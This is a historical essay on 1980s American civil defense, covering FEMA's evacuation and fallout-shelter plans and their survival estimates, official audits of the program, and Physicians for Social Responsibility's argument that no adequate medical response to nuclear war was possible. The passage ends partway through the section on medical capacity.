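# Civil defense promises and the physicians' "no medical response" message in the 1980s nuclear debate

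## Background: civil defense, antinuclear physicians and the freeze campaign

Civil defense means government measures to help civilians survive an attack, such as warning, shelters and evacuation. In the early 1980s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which ran US civil defense, told Americans that most of them could survive a nuclear war through evacuation and shelter. Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR), a group of US doctors who campaigned against nuclear war, replied that no adequate medical care would be possible afterwards, so prevention was the only reasonable medical response. In the same years a campaign to freeze the American and Soviet arsenals spread across the country. People who learned they could not protect themselves may have turned to politics instead, but the timing alone does not show this. The question also matters to people who write warnings about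 artificial intelligence, because they have to decide what, if anything, to tell individuals to do for themselves.

### Blast, heat and fallout

A nuclear explosion sends out a flash of heat that burns exposed skin and starts fires, then a wave of pressure, or blast, that knocks down buildings. Both act mostly within some miles of the explosion, and the worst is over within hours. When a bomb bursts at or near the ground, the fireball also draws up soil and debris, which become radioactive, drift downwind and settle as fallout over the following hours and days. The historian Boyer (1984) recounts in *From Activism to Apathy* that American hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific in 1954 spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles and sickened Japanese fishermen 85 miles away.

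A fallout shelter puts earth or concrete between people and these particles until the radiation dies down. The radiation falls quickly at first. As a rule of thumb, the dose rate drops tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so a rate of 1,000 units after one hour becomes about 100 after seven hours, 10 after two days and 1 after two weeks. An ordinary basement can therefore save lives a hundred miles downwind, though it may do nothing for people a mile from the bomb. Evacuation takes people out of reach of the blast and heat if they get enough warning, but they still need shelter from fallout wherever they end up.

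### Civil defense before 1979

American policy alternated between these two remedies, and Congress funded neither on the scale that planners wanted. President Truman set up the Federal Civil Defense Administration during the Korean War. The agency first requested $403 million, including $250 million to start a shelter program, and Congress granted $31.75 million. *American Civil Defense 1945*, a history by a FEMA planner (Blanchard, 1985), attributes the shortfall partly to the agency's officials being unable to say how many lives the $250 million would save.

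After the Soviet hydrogen explosion of 1953, the agency's director, Val Peterson, decided that the cities were doomed and switched from shelters to evacuation. The 1954 Pacific tests soon undercut that policy by showing that fallout could kill evacuees far from any target. One plan called for evacuees to dig trenches beside the highways and cover them with tarpaper. In 1957 an advisory panel, the Gaither Committee, urged President Eisenhower to spend $25 billion on fallout shelters, which it thought would prevent nearly half of the expected casualties. Eisenhower, who wanted balanced budgets and calmer relations with Moscow, declined. For most Americans, civil defense in these years meant sirens, school air-raid drills and films on how to survive.

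The shelter boom came in 1961. In May President Kennedy asked Congress for a national shelter program. He called it insurance against an irrational attack or an accident, and said it could neither guarantee protection from blast nor deter an enemy. In July, during the confrontation with the Soviet Union over Berlin, he gave a more alarming speech that did not make clear what citizens should do. Requests for advice poured in, and the administration sent out 35 million copies of a hastily written booklet. Some families built private shelters, and some of those families stocked guns to keep their neighbors out. Kennedy disliked the panic and moved to a quieter program of public shelters in existing buildings. By his death in November 1963, surveyors had found 110 million shelter spaces, about 14 million of them stocked with supplies.

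Blanchard dates the turning point to March 1964, when a Senate subcommittee deferred a bill to subsidize new shelters after President Johnson failed to back it. Annual funding fell from $105.2 million to $60.5 million over Johnson's term. The doctrine of mutual assured destruction also weakened the case for civil defense. Under that doctrine, each superpower was safe because either could devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike, so a country that protected its population would upset the balance. The Nixon administration shifted the program toward floods and other peacetime disasters, and the shelter supplies ran out.

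Evacuation returned in 1975 as crisis relocation, a plan to move people out of likely target areas during an international crisis, before any attack. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger argued that the United States should be able to respond in kind if the Soviet Union evacuated its own cities to intimidate Washington, and that relocation would reduce deaths if an attack seemed imminent. In 1978, a directive from President Carter went further than Kennedy had and made civil defense part of the strategy of deterrence. But in 1979, the year Carter merged civil defense into the new FEMA, Congress voted the program its lowest budget ever, adjusted for inflation.

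FEMA inherited an ambitious plan and very few resources to carry it out. Yoshpe (1981), in *Our Missing Shield*, a history FEMA commissioned, concluded that three decades of effort had produced only a "marginal" program. Both Yoshpe and Blanchard wanted a larger program and blamed politicians for the lack of one, so their low opinion of the existing program carries some weight.

### The physicians

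PSR began with a lecture in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in March 1961. Bernard Lown, a Harvard cardiologist, and his junior colleague Sidney Alexander went to hear Philip Noel-Baker, a British disarmament campaigner who had won the Nobel Peace Prize. Alexander (2013), in *The origins of Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR)*, recalls a talk about radioactivity from weapons tests, which was turning up in children's teeth. Lown, in his memoir *Prescription For Survival*, instead recalls a warning that countries that kept stockpiling such weapons would eventually use them. Within days Lown gathered Boston doctors in his living room, among them Victor Sidel and Jack Geiger. They found almost nothing in print on what a hydrogen bomb would do to the people of an American city, and decided to write it themselves.

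The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results on May 31, 1962. The editor, Joseph Garland, had at first turned the articles down as political. The articles based their scenario on a congressional committee's estimate of the weapons the Soviet Union would aim at Massachusetts, with a 20-megaton bomb (equal to 20 million tons of TNT) exploding at ground level in Boston. According to Miller's summary in *Chain Reactions* (2018), even deep blast shelters would fail within four miles of the explosion. People in shelters as far out as fifteen miles would probably die too, under collapsing buildings or from lack of oxygen as fires burned above them.

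The medical argument rested on the ratio of injured people to doctors. About a tenth of Boston's 6,500 physicians would be alive, unhurt and able to work, leaving roughly 1,700 injured people for each doctor. At ten minutes a patient, seeing them all would take about 283 hours, or fourteen working days of twenty hours each. The authors estimated that it would take eight to fourteen days for every injured person to be seen once, and that most of the fatally injured would die without seeing a doctor. Doctors would also have no X-rays, blood, drugs or beds. Later accounts disagree about the totals. Lown gives a million dead at once and another million with fatal injuries, while Miller gives two million immediate deaths and a million injured. Either set of figures supports the argument, because a few hundred doctors would face about a million patients. The authors concluded that physicians must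 "explore a new area of preventive medicine, the prevention of thermonuclear war."

Lown later claimed that these articles "stilled the shelter frenzy". That is doubtful, because by Blanchard's account public interest in civil defense had sunk almost to its earlier level by the start of 1962, months before the articles came out. Lown also concluded from them that there was "no place to hide", but they showed only that shelters would fail in and around a city hit by a very large bomb. Kennedy's program was mainly meant to protect people farther away from fallout, and he had admitted that it could not promise protection from blast. So the two sides were already talking partly about different people in different places.

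PSR grew to several hundred members nationwide and then dwindled. Alexander blames détente (the easing of relations with Moscow), the Vietnam War and domestic troubles. The antinuclear movement as a whole also declined after the 1963 treaty that ended atmospheric tests. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans had named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, and by 1965 only 16 percent did. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton explained the change as psychic numbing, in which people shut out feeling about a threat too terrible to face. Boyer finds the idea suggestive but incomplete, since it cannot explain why concern rises in some years and collapses in others. He adds more ordinary causes: treaties that gave an impression of progress, tests that had moved underground and out of sight, and the Vietnam War, which took up the activists' energy.

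Helen Caldicott, an Australian pediatrician, began reviving PSR in 1978 with the help of Sidel and other early members. In 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania partially melted down. The American College of Physicians' *The Medical Consequences of Radiation Accidents and Nuclear War* (1982) counted it as the fourth such accident in America since 1952. The accident forced ordinary doctors to think about radiation.

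Lown took the idea abroad. In 1979 he met Evgeni Chazov, a leading Soviet cardiologist and an old acquaintance, in Geneva, where they agreed to hold an international conference, according to *The Second Congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War*. This led to International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), which held its first congress at Airlie, Virginia, in March 1981. In IPPNW's *1981 Airlie House Congress Declaration*, delegates said that even Hiroshima and Nagasaki were not adequate precedents for a modern nuclear war. PSR became the American affiliate, and IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985.

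### The return of nuclear worry and the freeze proposal

The doctors were reviving their campaign as relations between the superpowers broke down. In December 1979 NATO decided to put new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Carter then asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range weapons. Reports of a huge Soviet civil defense program had already led some American strategists to argue that Moscow was preparing to fight and survive a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan won the presidency in 1980 on a promise to rearm, and he and his officials talked loosely about "limited nuclear war". *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, Time's 1982 report on the growing alarm, quoted PSR's director, Thomas Halsted, complaining of official pronouncements "that nuclear weapons are usable and that nuclear wars are winnable".

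Randall Forsberg, who wrote the freeze proposal, had worked as an editor at a peace research institute in Stockholm and was studying arms control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Peace groups were then calling for the United States to stop building nuclear weapons unilaterally. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them in 1979 that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop. She began drafting the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" that December and published it in April 1980.

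The Call asked the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, as well as missiles and new planes meant mainly to carry them. Each side would keep what it had, which Forsberg regarded as rough parity. She told Time that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people." The proposal drew little notice until some Massachusetts districts voted for it in November 1980. Critics attacked it at length, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* called it a false answer to a real problem.

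Forsberg proposed the freeze for reasons of arms control and political appeal. The physicians' message did not lead to the proposal, though it may have helped the freeze gain supporters.

### Kinds of efficacy, and the claim to be tested

Psychologists call a message that describes a threat in order to change what people think or do a fear appeal. What people do after hearing one may depend on what they believe they can achieve, and "efficacy" covers several different beliefs of this sort:

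- Self-efficacy is the belief that one is able to carry out a recommended action. A smoker has it if she thinks she could get through a month without cigarettes.
- Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action would reduce the threat. The same smoker may be sure that she could quit and still doubt that quitting would do her lungs any good at her age.
- Personal protective efficacy is the belief that one's own preparations would help oneself and one's family survive. A man on the Gulf Coast has it if he expects boarded windows and stored water to bring his household through a hurricane.
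- Political efficacy is the belief that citizens' political action can change what governments do. A parent has it if she thinks that letters to the city council could get a crossing guard for a dangerous corner.
- Collective efficacy is the belief that a group acting together can reach its goal. Tenants have it if they expect the landlord to fix the boiler once they all withhold the rent.

With its plans, FEMA offered Americans personal protective efficacy, the belief that they could protect themselves in a nuclear war, and PSR's doctors set out to undermine that belief. The redirection claim is that people who are told they cannot protect themselves join others in demanding prevention. Lown comes close to this claim in his memoir. He writes that the doctors made millions aware that medicine had nothing to offer and that nobody could hide from fallout, and that mass involvement in the antinuclear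 movement then forced governments to negotiate. For the claim to be true, people must have believed the doctors, lost faith in their own preparations, and demanded prevention for that reason rather than because of Reagan or the new missiles.

They might also have given up. Officials in the Eisenhower administration worried about both outcomes when the film *On the Beach* came out in December 1959. It showed the last survivors of a nuclear war waiting to die in Australia. The civil defense director told the cabinet that the film hurt preparedness because it left people with "a feeling of utter hopelessness." Analysts at the State Department and the US Information Agency feared that audiences would want "radical solutions" to the arms race.

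The record before 1979 does not fit the redirection claim very well. The government promoted civil defense most heavily between the mid-1950s and 1962, when the early antinuclear movement was also strongest, and the two then declined together. Boyer lists the drills and sirens among the causes of nuclear fear, and their disappearance among the reasons it declined. If he is right, an offer of protection can lead people to protest, because it reminds them of the danger. FEMA's promises could then have contributed as much to the protests of the early 1980s as the doctors' denial of those promises did.

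## What evacuation and shelter plans promised the individual

By the early 1980s FEMA's main plan for protecting Americans from a nuclear attack was to have them leave the cities before it came. The agency had listed some 400 risk areas: 63 around missile fields, bomber bases and submarine ports, about 250 metropolitan areas of more than 50,000 people, and about 100 other places of military or economic importance. In *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Plan For Revitalizing U.S. Civil Defense* (1984), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that about 145 million people, two-thirds of the country, lived in these areas. In a severe crisis they would go to nearby small towns and farmland, the "host areas", and build fallout shelters there. President Reagan wanted to spend $4.2 billion over seven years on this plan and its supporting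 systems.

### From crisis to emergence

Evacuation works only if it ends before the attack starts. In *Candidate U.S. Civil Defense Programs*, a comparison of possible programs for FEMA's predecessor, the consultants Sullivan, Heller and Aldridge (1978) assumed that the President would order emergency preparations at least a week before ordering people to move. The attack might then follow within minutes, hours or days. FEMA counted on having three to seven days. It thought a surprise attack very unlikely, because the Soviet Union would need at least a week to evacuate its own cities and would expose them to retaliation if it attacked before doing so.

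The planners imagined a confrontation between American and Soviet troops, perhaps in Europe or near an oil field, that worsened over days or weeks. FEMA's household booklet, *Protection in the Nuclear Age* (1985), advised people to use this time to gather two weeks of food and water, pack their important papers in a metal box, fill the car with gasoline and check the locks. Families who lived out of earshot of a siren were to take turns listening to the radio around the clock. Local officials had to spread these instructions without making the crisis worse. In *The Last Picture Show*, the journalist Zuckerman (1982) reports that FEMA preferred to let local officials decide when to put its civil defense film on television. If the federal government asked for a national broadcast, Soviet leaders might conclude that the United States was preparing for war.

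Evacuation depended on an order from the President and the governors, and citizens could only wait for it. An order that came too late would leave people at home or on the road when the attack came. If it came weeks too early, millions of evacuees would use up the host towns' supplies while the cities stood idle.

FEMA bought several pages in the telephone books of four areas near Air Force bases to print exact evacuation instructions. One of the areas was Plattsburgh, New York, a town of about 21,000. Residents who lived south of the Saranac River were to take Highways 22, I-87 and 374 to the town of Dannemora and report to St. Joseph's Grade School, where officials would assign them space in a school, church or other public building. They had to leave their pets behind. FEMA encouraged them to pack food, tools, work clothes, soap and toilet paper, and to take their credit cards and wills.

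New York City was a much harder case. Under a prototype plan that Zuckerman describes, officials would release people in small groups by ZIP code, license plate and birth date. In ZIP code 10024, drivers whose plates began with AZ might hear on the radio that they should leave at once for the George Washington Bridge, along with people without cars who were born on the fifteenth of a month. Their neighbors with AB plates, or born on the twentieth, might have to wait twelve hours and then head for the Lincoln Tunnel. The plan could work only if people who expected a nuclear attack waited half a day while others left. TIME's *Dig a Hole* describes a similar rule in the Washington plan, under which cars with odd-numbered plates would wait until the even-numbered ones had left.

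FEMA told skeptics that people who had studied earlier evacuations, in peace and war, expected evacuees to be overwhelmingly constructive and law-abiding. Social scientists at workshops held by Sullivan, Heller and Aldridge also thought the public would cooperate. The record of natural disasters gives this some support. But the United States had never tried an evacuation of anything like this size, and cars could run out of gasoline in tunnels even if drivers cooperated.

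On arrival, evacuees would depend on their hosts. FEMA had drafted press releases asking residents of host towns to offer a spare bed to families who would otherwise sleep on the floor of a public building. The towns would also have to find food, water and toilets for them. Neighboring governments had sometimes not discussed these arrangements. Virginia had designated counties to receive people from Maryland and the District of Columbia, but its planners told GAO that there had been virtually no coordination with either.

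Few host towns had enough good shelters, so once evacuees arrived they would have to pile earth against the walls and on the roofs of existing buildings, or dig trenches and cover them. In *Civil-Defense Needs of High-Risk Areas of the United States*, Sullivan, Hulburt and colleagues (1979) estimated that this would take about a cubic yard of earth per person, or 70 to 100 buckets. Without a bulldozer, 300 people sheltering in a school would have to move more than 20,000 buckets.

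FEMA gave households detailed, practical advice on sheltering from fallout. Four inches of concrete provide the same shielding as seven inches of earth or fourteen inches of books. A family with a basement could put a sturdy workbench in the deepest corner, load it with as much heavy material as it would bear, and stack more around the sides. They could also move dressers into place as walls and then fill the drawers with earth. People without better shelter could stay in a cabin boat at least 200 feet offshore, in at least five feet of water, and sweep the fallout off the deck.

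The physics is sound, though some of this seems absurd. The civil defense agency had also tried out improvised shelters on about four dozen families, and Sullivan, Hulburt and colleagues took the trials as conclusive evidence that any family could build one in a day or two. They admitted that frozen ground would be a problem in the north for several months of the year. The Center for Defense Information, a Washington group critical of the program, estimated in *President Reagan's Civil Defense Program* (1982) that shelters for 10,000 people could take 300,000 to 500,000 logs.

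If an attack came, sirens would sound a wavering note for three to five minutes, and everyone was to go to shelter and stay there. People who saw a flash were to look away and take cover. Fallout would then take at least 15 to 30 minutes to arrive, and FEMA suggested they use that time to stamp out burning curtains and throw smoldering furniture outdoors. FEMA acknowledged that existing public shelters would not protect anyone against blast, that even a blast shelter would not withstand a direct hit, and that most people within a few miles of an explosion would die or suffer serious injuries.

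Warning was a weak point. Sullivan, Hulburt and colleagues rated the sirens marginally effective by day and almost useless while people slept. The government had once considered a radio signal that could switch on television sets in people's homes, and built one transmitter in Maryland. An official told Zuckerman that the idea was dropped after Watergate because nobody wanted to tell the public that the government would control something inside their televisions. FEMA instead relied on people to follow the crisis on the radio and knock on their neighbors' doors.

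Families would then stay in shelter for anything from a few days to two weeks, with at least a quart of water per person per day, about half their usual food and a bucket with a lid for a toilet. No cheap radiation meter was on sale, so they would have to wait for local officials to tell them by radio when to come out. GAO's auditors visited 11 of the 607 radio stations that FEMA counted as fully protected, and found faults at all 11, such as too little fuel, food or shielding, that might keep them off the air. According to FEMA's own data, 2,713 of the 3,063 emergency centers from which officials would direct local operations did not meet its standards. Those who emerged safely would face rationing, which the Department of Agriculture planned to set at six eggs and four pounds of cereal per person per week. They would also have to rely on whatever medical care remained, the main target of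 the physicians' criticism.

### The film, the newspaper articles and the shovels

FEMA's booklet had the same title as a 27-minute animated film that the agency intended television stations to show when an attack looked likely. Viewers would hear a sample of the siren and learn how to improvise a shelter. At the end, the narrator says the greatest danger is hopelessness, "the fear that nuclear attack would mean the end of our world". He warns that people who believed this might lie down and die for nothing, "for protection is possible."

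FEMA had also sent more than 5,000 local civil defense offices a set of 15 newspaper articles, ready to print in a crisis. The last was headlined "Would Survivors of Nuclear Attack Envy the Dead?" Its answer was that experts said no, and that with reasonable protective measures the country could survive and recover "within a relatively few years." FEMA estimated that the articles and films alone could increase the number of survivors by 8 to 12 percent of the population, or about 20 million people.

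That estimate explains why FEMA worried so much about despair. People who think shelter is pointless may not go down to the basement that would have saved them from fallout, though their beliefs would make no difference close to the explosion.

According to later research on fear appeals, people act on a warning only if they believe that they can do what it recommends (self-efficacy) and that doing so will work (response efficacy). The materials encouraged both beliefs. Lists, diagrams and road numbers gave readers self-efficacy, because almost anyone can fill a drawer with earth or drive to Dannemora. Assurances that protection was possible and that the country would recover gave them response efficacy. The trials with families suggest that FEMA had good grounds for telling people they could follow the instructions. Whether following them would work depended on when the President gave the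 order, where the Soviet missiles fell and whether the host town had water, none of which the household controlled.

However, FEMA kept most of this material in reserve. The Center for Defense Information pointed out that the planners wanted only passive acceptance from the public in peacetime and would ask for active help in a rapid "surge" just before a war. FEMA's director of public affairs, James Holton, told Zuckerman that the agency had to work "in a low-key way, at least for now". People could see the film if they asked, but the articles stayed in civil defense offices. Many Americans therefore probably first heard of FEMA's promise from journalists, critics or officials who explained it badly. That makes it harder to argue that the physicians took away confidence that FEMA had already given people.

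Thomas K. Jones, a Deputy Under Secretary of Defense and former missile planner at Boeing, told Robert Scheer of the *Los Angeles Times* that Americans might survive in a hole covered with doors and three feet of earth. "Everyone's going to make it," he said, "if there are enough shovels to go around." He also said that without adequate protection half the country would die and recovery would take a couple of generations, but he thought that with Soviet methods recovery might take two to four years.

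FEMA's booklet included plans for the door-covered trench that Jones described. But FEMA claimed that at best 80 percent of Americans might survive, while Jones said everyone would. He also made a week-long operation by federal, state and local governments sound like a matter of having enough shovels. The remark caused an uproar, and a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee summoned him to explain it. The Pentagon first sent another official, Richard Perle, but the senators insisted on hearing Jones himself. He testified on March 31, 1982, and said that people had misinterpreted him. Scheer replied that he had the interview on tape, according to Truthdig's *Thomas K. Jones, Arms Negotiator Who Made the Derided 'Enough Shovels' Remark*, which draws on the *New York Times* obituary. Scheer later titled his book *With Enough Shovels*.

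The remark made civil defense easy to laugh at. *A Blast from the Past*, a magazine article, quotes it among Jones's "dithering absurdities" and describes a group in the town of Becket that founded the Becket League to Assist the Scorched and Terrified, or BLAST. Other planners were ridiculed too. Two government researchers worked out that fewer survivors would get cancer if older people left the shelters first to do necessary jobs, since they had fewer years of life to lose. The columnist Mary McGrory imagined the elderly strapped into their walkers and sent out into the ashes with a shopping list.

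Jones's remark probably also helped the freeze campaign, but nobody can say by how much. According to Baker's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* (2018), the threat felt suddenly close partly because officials hinted that the United States could fight and win a nuclear war. Jones's confidence about recovery fits that description. But the same officials were also buying new weapons, and Massachusetts districts had voted for a freeze before Reagan took office.

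### Eighty percent against forty

FEMA's central claim was that up to 80 percent of Americans would survive a large attack if people evacuated the risk areas first, compared with about 40 percent under existing civil defense. The difference is nearly 90 million people. Both figures refer to initial survival. GAO noted that people would still need fallout protection, food, water and medical supplies to stay alive.

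In the planners' own studies, the higher figure depended on a complete system. Sullivan, Hulburt and colleagues gave "some 80 percent" for a system with working communications, radiation meters, trained staff and rehearsals. They cited civil defense agency calculations that "paper plans" alone would give only about half the lifesaving. If that means half of the 40-point gain, survival after a successful evacuation would be nearer 60 percent than 80.

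The promised protection also depended on Soviet targeting. In their 1978 study, Sullivan, Heller and Aldridge estimated that a large attack in the mid-1980s would kill 60 to 80 percent of the population without relocation and about 10 percent with it. If the Soviet Union knew the relocation plans and aimed at the evacuees, the toll would be 20 to 30 percent. Alabama's civil defense director, Sam Slone, replied to this worry that the Soviets could not retarget enough weapons to cover so many areas. The 1978 figures partly support him, since even targeted evacuees fared far better than people who stayed in the cities. But the figures assume that everyone had reached the host areas and had some protection there.

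The two percentages do not tell a family what to expect, because they leave open how likely a successful evacuation was. Call p the chance that, in a crisis that ends in an attack, the government orders an evacuation and people complete it in time. If it fails, suppose that survival stays at 40 percent. Expected survival is then

0.8p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.4p.

FEMA estimated that 80 percent of the population would survive an attack if evacuation was completed first, and 40 percent if it was not. If the chance of completing it in time is one in four, expected survival is 50 percent. At even odds, it is 60 percent. Someone who thought that governments would delay the order, or that the Soviets would attack before the evacuation was finished, could accept both of FEMA's figures, put the chance at one in four, and expect the plan to raise survival by only ten percentage points.

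Even this is generous, because it treats a failed evacuation as no worse than none. People in a traffic jam have left their basements and not yet reached new ones. A car gives little protection against blast or fallout, and the queue at a bridge may be well within range of the bomb meant for the city. Suppose that an attack catches the evacuation halfway with probability r, and that a share s of the population survives in that case, with s below 0.4. Expected survival becomes

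0.4 + 0.4p − (0.4 − s)r.

Nobody knows what share of people would survive an attack that caught them on the road, but suppose it is 20 percent, and keep the chance that the evacuation finishes before the attack at one in four. If the chance that the attack comes during the evacuation is also one in four, expected survival falls from 50 percent to 45. If that chance is one in two, the plan does not improve expected survival, and if it is higher, more people would be expected to survive by staying at home. A slow evacuation or a late order could therefore make the plan cause deaths.

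### What the official assessments found

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had made the same point in its 1979 report *The Effects of Nuclear War*, which the Atomic Archive reproduces. If the attack came during the evacuation, more people might die than if nobody had tried to leave. OTA still concluded that evacuation would save many lives if people had time to find or build shelter, if the attackers did not target the places they had gone to, and if the attackers did hit the places they had left. The last condition matters because people who leave a city that is not bombed gain nothing and may end up under heavier fallout than at home.

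The feasibility of evacuation depended heavily on geography. OTA expected evacuation to need little planning in thinly populated regions. It was also feasible in parts of the Midwest and South, though fallout from attacks on missile fields might force people to travel farther. It might "prove impossible" between Boston and Washington and between Sacramento and San Diego, where there were few places to house tens of millions of evacuees. Plattsburgh was therefore a poor guide to what most people at risk could expect. OTA also worried that an American President might order an evacuation only after a Soviet one had begun, leaving Americans less time than the Soviets.

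OTA wrote that "no one at all" believed American civil defense was effective, even though the country had more fallout shelter spaces than people and drivers emptied the cities every holiday weekend. Some parts of the system were missing or had decayed, and a shelter could not keep people alive without water.

Five years later, GAO reviewed FEMA's progress and found that the crisis relocation program was mostly not in working order. GAO did not judge whether the program's assumptions were right or take a position on how much Congress should spend. By the end of fiscal year 1983, planners had finished 1,489 of the 3,135 initial plans FEMA wanted, which covered only moving and receiving evacuees. FEMA had completed none of the fuller plans for feeding evacuees and keeping services running. Only 5 of the 30 most populous risk areas, home to about 84 million people, had even an initial plan.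 States had tended to plan for small, easy places first, and FEMA had told them to give priority to areas around strategic bases, which the Soviets would almost certainly strike. At the rate GAO observed, the initial plans might not all be ready before the 1990s.

The program was also short of money. FEMA asked for $252.3 million for 1983 and got $147.9 million. It planned to spend over a billion dollars on stocking shelters, but Congress gave it nothing for that in 1983 or 1984. FEMA also didn't get the money in 1983 to print instructions in some 5,000 telephone directories, so most Americans never got directions like Plattsburgh's. FEMA told GAO that it generally agreed with the facts, knew about many of the faults and was correcting them as well as its small staff allowed.

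GAO's findings mean that the 80 percent figure described a system that nobody had built. A defender of the program could argue that this showed a need for more money, and the findings are consistent with that. But for a resident of Chicago or Los Angeles in 1984, the 40 percent figure was more relevant to her chances in an attack that year. Local governments were also starting to refuse to take part, which made it even less likely that the complete system would be built.

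### Would civil defense make war more or less likely?

The administration defended the $4.2 billion as a strategic measure as well as a way to save lives. The directive Reagan signed in 1982 listed deterrence, stability and protection from coercion among its aims. FEMA's director, Louis Giuffrida, told Congress that civil defense planning reduced the Soviets' ability to coerce the United States with "nuclear blackmail." Schlesinger had made much the same argument for relocation in the 1970s. He said that if Soviet leaders evacuated their cities, they would have less to lose from a war than the Americans and could use that advantage to extract concessions.

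The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* (1984) develops this argument. It says Soviet leaders had never accepted that each side should leave its people exposed, and cites a Soviet program with about 100,000 full-time staff, at least 15,000 shelters and a budget of $2 to $3 billion a year. If only one side could limit its losses, it might come to believe it could strike and survive. Equal protection on both sides would remove that temptation. The paper concedes that critics were right about weaknesses in both countries' programs, such as poor training and problems with transport and food. It proposes adding weapons that would shoot down most incoming missiles, so that shelters and evacuation would have to cope only with the few that got through. Those weapons did not exist, so the paper was arguing for a different and much larger program than the one FEMA had.

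Opponents argued that protection would destabilize a crisis. Under mutual assured destruction, a government that starts evacuating its cities looks as if it is preparing to strike first. The other side then has a reason to fire before the evacuation is complete, while the evacuees are most exposed. OTA thought relocation might have this effect. The Center for Defense Information went further and described the whole program as part of Reagan's strategy for fighting a nuclear war. It quoted a Pentagon document, approved by Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, under which American nuclear forces "must prevail" even in a prolonged war. On this reading, civil defense was meant to make such plans credible to Moscow and tolerable to Americans, who would fear a war less if they had been told how to survive it.

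The Center had some evidence for this. Giuffrida said the administration was "trying to inject long-war mentality", and Reagan's directive called for civil defense to complement the nuclear forces. But Carter had already tied civil defense to deterrence in 1978, and a government can want its people to survive a war that it doesn't want. The directive doesn't show which motive mattered more.

The lifesaving estimates and the strategic argument can both be expressed in expected deaths, which depend on the chance of an attack multiplied by the share of people it kills. By FEMA's figures, an attack would kill 60 percent of the population without evacuation, and 50 percent if evacuation had a one-in-four chance of success. If having or using the plan raised the chance of an attack by more than a fifth (for example, from 10 percent to over 12), it would cause more deaths than it prevented. Any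 reduction in that chance would save more lives than FEMA claimed. With a perfect evacuation, the chance of an attack would have to triple before the plan did net harm.

The dispute was largely about how Soviet leaders would react, which neither side could test.

The actual program probably had little effect in either direction, because Congress funded only part of it. The full version would have cost more than $4.2 billion. FEMA was considering blast shelters for about 4 million essential workers and protection for industrial machinery, which together could have added up to $6 billion.

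FEMA's planners had a simpler reply to critics, which did not depend on Soviet psychology. They agreed that nuclear war would be "an unparalleled disaster", but held that it "need not be an unmitigated disaster". Holton complained that people who called nuclear war horrible and wanted to prevent it would not ask what to do if it happened anyway. The complaint is fair, because prevention can fail and a basement protects a family from fallout. But it is a better argument for cheap fallout protection and honest instructions than for moving 145 million people in a week.

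### Household preparedness in 2025 and 2026

Governments, mostly in Europe, have started giving households this kind of advice again since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but they promise much less. The European Commission's Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025 encouraged people to keep at least 72 hours of essential supplies. Between late November 2025 and January 2026, the Dutch government sent households a booklet with the same three-day target and advice on water, food, a radio and making a plan with family and neighbors. Sweden, which mailed a new edition of its brochure *In Case of Crisis or War* in late 2024, asks people to be able to manage for a week.

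The shopping lists look much like FEMA's, including the battery radio. The threats are broader and include power cuts, floods, cyberattacks and sabotage as well as war. Households that prepare are promised a few days of tolerable living until services recover, which most families can manage with a cupboard and some bottled water. Their preparation also lets emergency workers help others first.

Governments still give nuclear advice, but in a reduced form. Swedish officials tell people to take cover as they would in an air raid, and explain that radiation falls sharply after a couple of days. In the United States, FEMA uses its Ready campaign to tell people to get inside the nearest solid building, go to the basement or the middle, and stay there for 24 hours unless officials say otherwise. This keeps the soundest part of the 1980s advice, sheltering from fallout close to where people already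 are, but drops the mass evacuation beforehand. None of these campaigns includes a national survival rate.

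## Why physicians said there could be no medical response

FEMA's forecast that up to 80 percent of Americans could survive an attack counted everyone alive just after it, including people with severe burns, crushed limbs or radiation sickness. The physicians asked who would treat them. In 1962, PSR's founders had estimated that an attack on Boston would leave about 1,700 injured people for each working doctor. The American College of Physicians, the professional body for specialists in internal medicine, made the same reasoning official policy in April 1982, when its regents declared that there could be "no adequate medical preparedness" for nuclear war and that prevention was the only reasonable medical response.

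In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A nuclear explosion over a city would injure hundreds of thousands of people at once.
2. It would also wreck most of the city's hospitals and kill or injure most of its doctors and nurses.
3. Many of the injured would need weeks of intensive care.
4. Blood, drugs and power would run out, and in a large war no other city could send more.
5. Doctors could therefore give adequate care to only a tiny fraction of the injured.
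6. When doctors cannot treat a condition, they should try to prevent it.
7. So preventing nuclear war is the only reasonable medical response to it.

Most of this argument rests on facts and arithmetic, and it holds up well for a large war, but the word "only" in its conclusion is a weak point.

### One bomb on Detroit

The College took its main example from the Office of Technology Assessment, which had estimated what a one-megaton bomb would do to Detroit. The explosion would kill 250,000 people, injure 500,000, and destroy property over 70 square miles, roughly the area within five miles of the center. Detroit and its surroundings had 18,000 hospital beds, of which no more than 5,000 would remain relatively undamaged, or at most one for every hundred injured people.

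This ratio is due more to the number of injured people than to the loss of hospitals. Even if all 18,000 beds survived, there would be about 28 injured people for each. If patients already filled three-quarters of the beds that did survive, which was about normal for American hospitals at the time, there would be 400 injured people for each free bed.

The College used figures from Hiroshima for the loss of medical staff. The bomb killed 65 of the city's 150 physicians outright and wounded most of the others. It left 1,654 of the 1,780 nurses dead or too badly hurt to work. Doctors and nurses tend to work near the center of a city, so they would probably suffer worse losses than the population as a whole.

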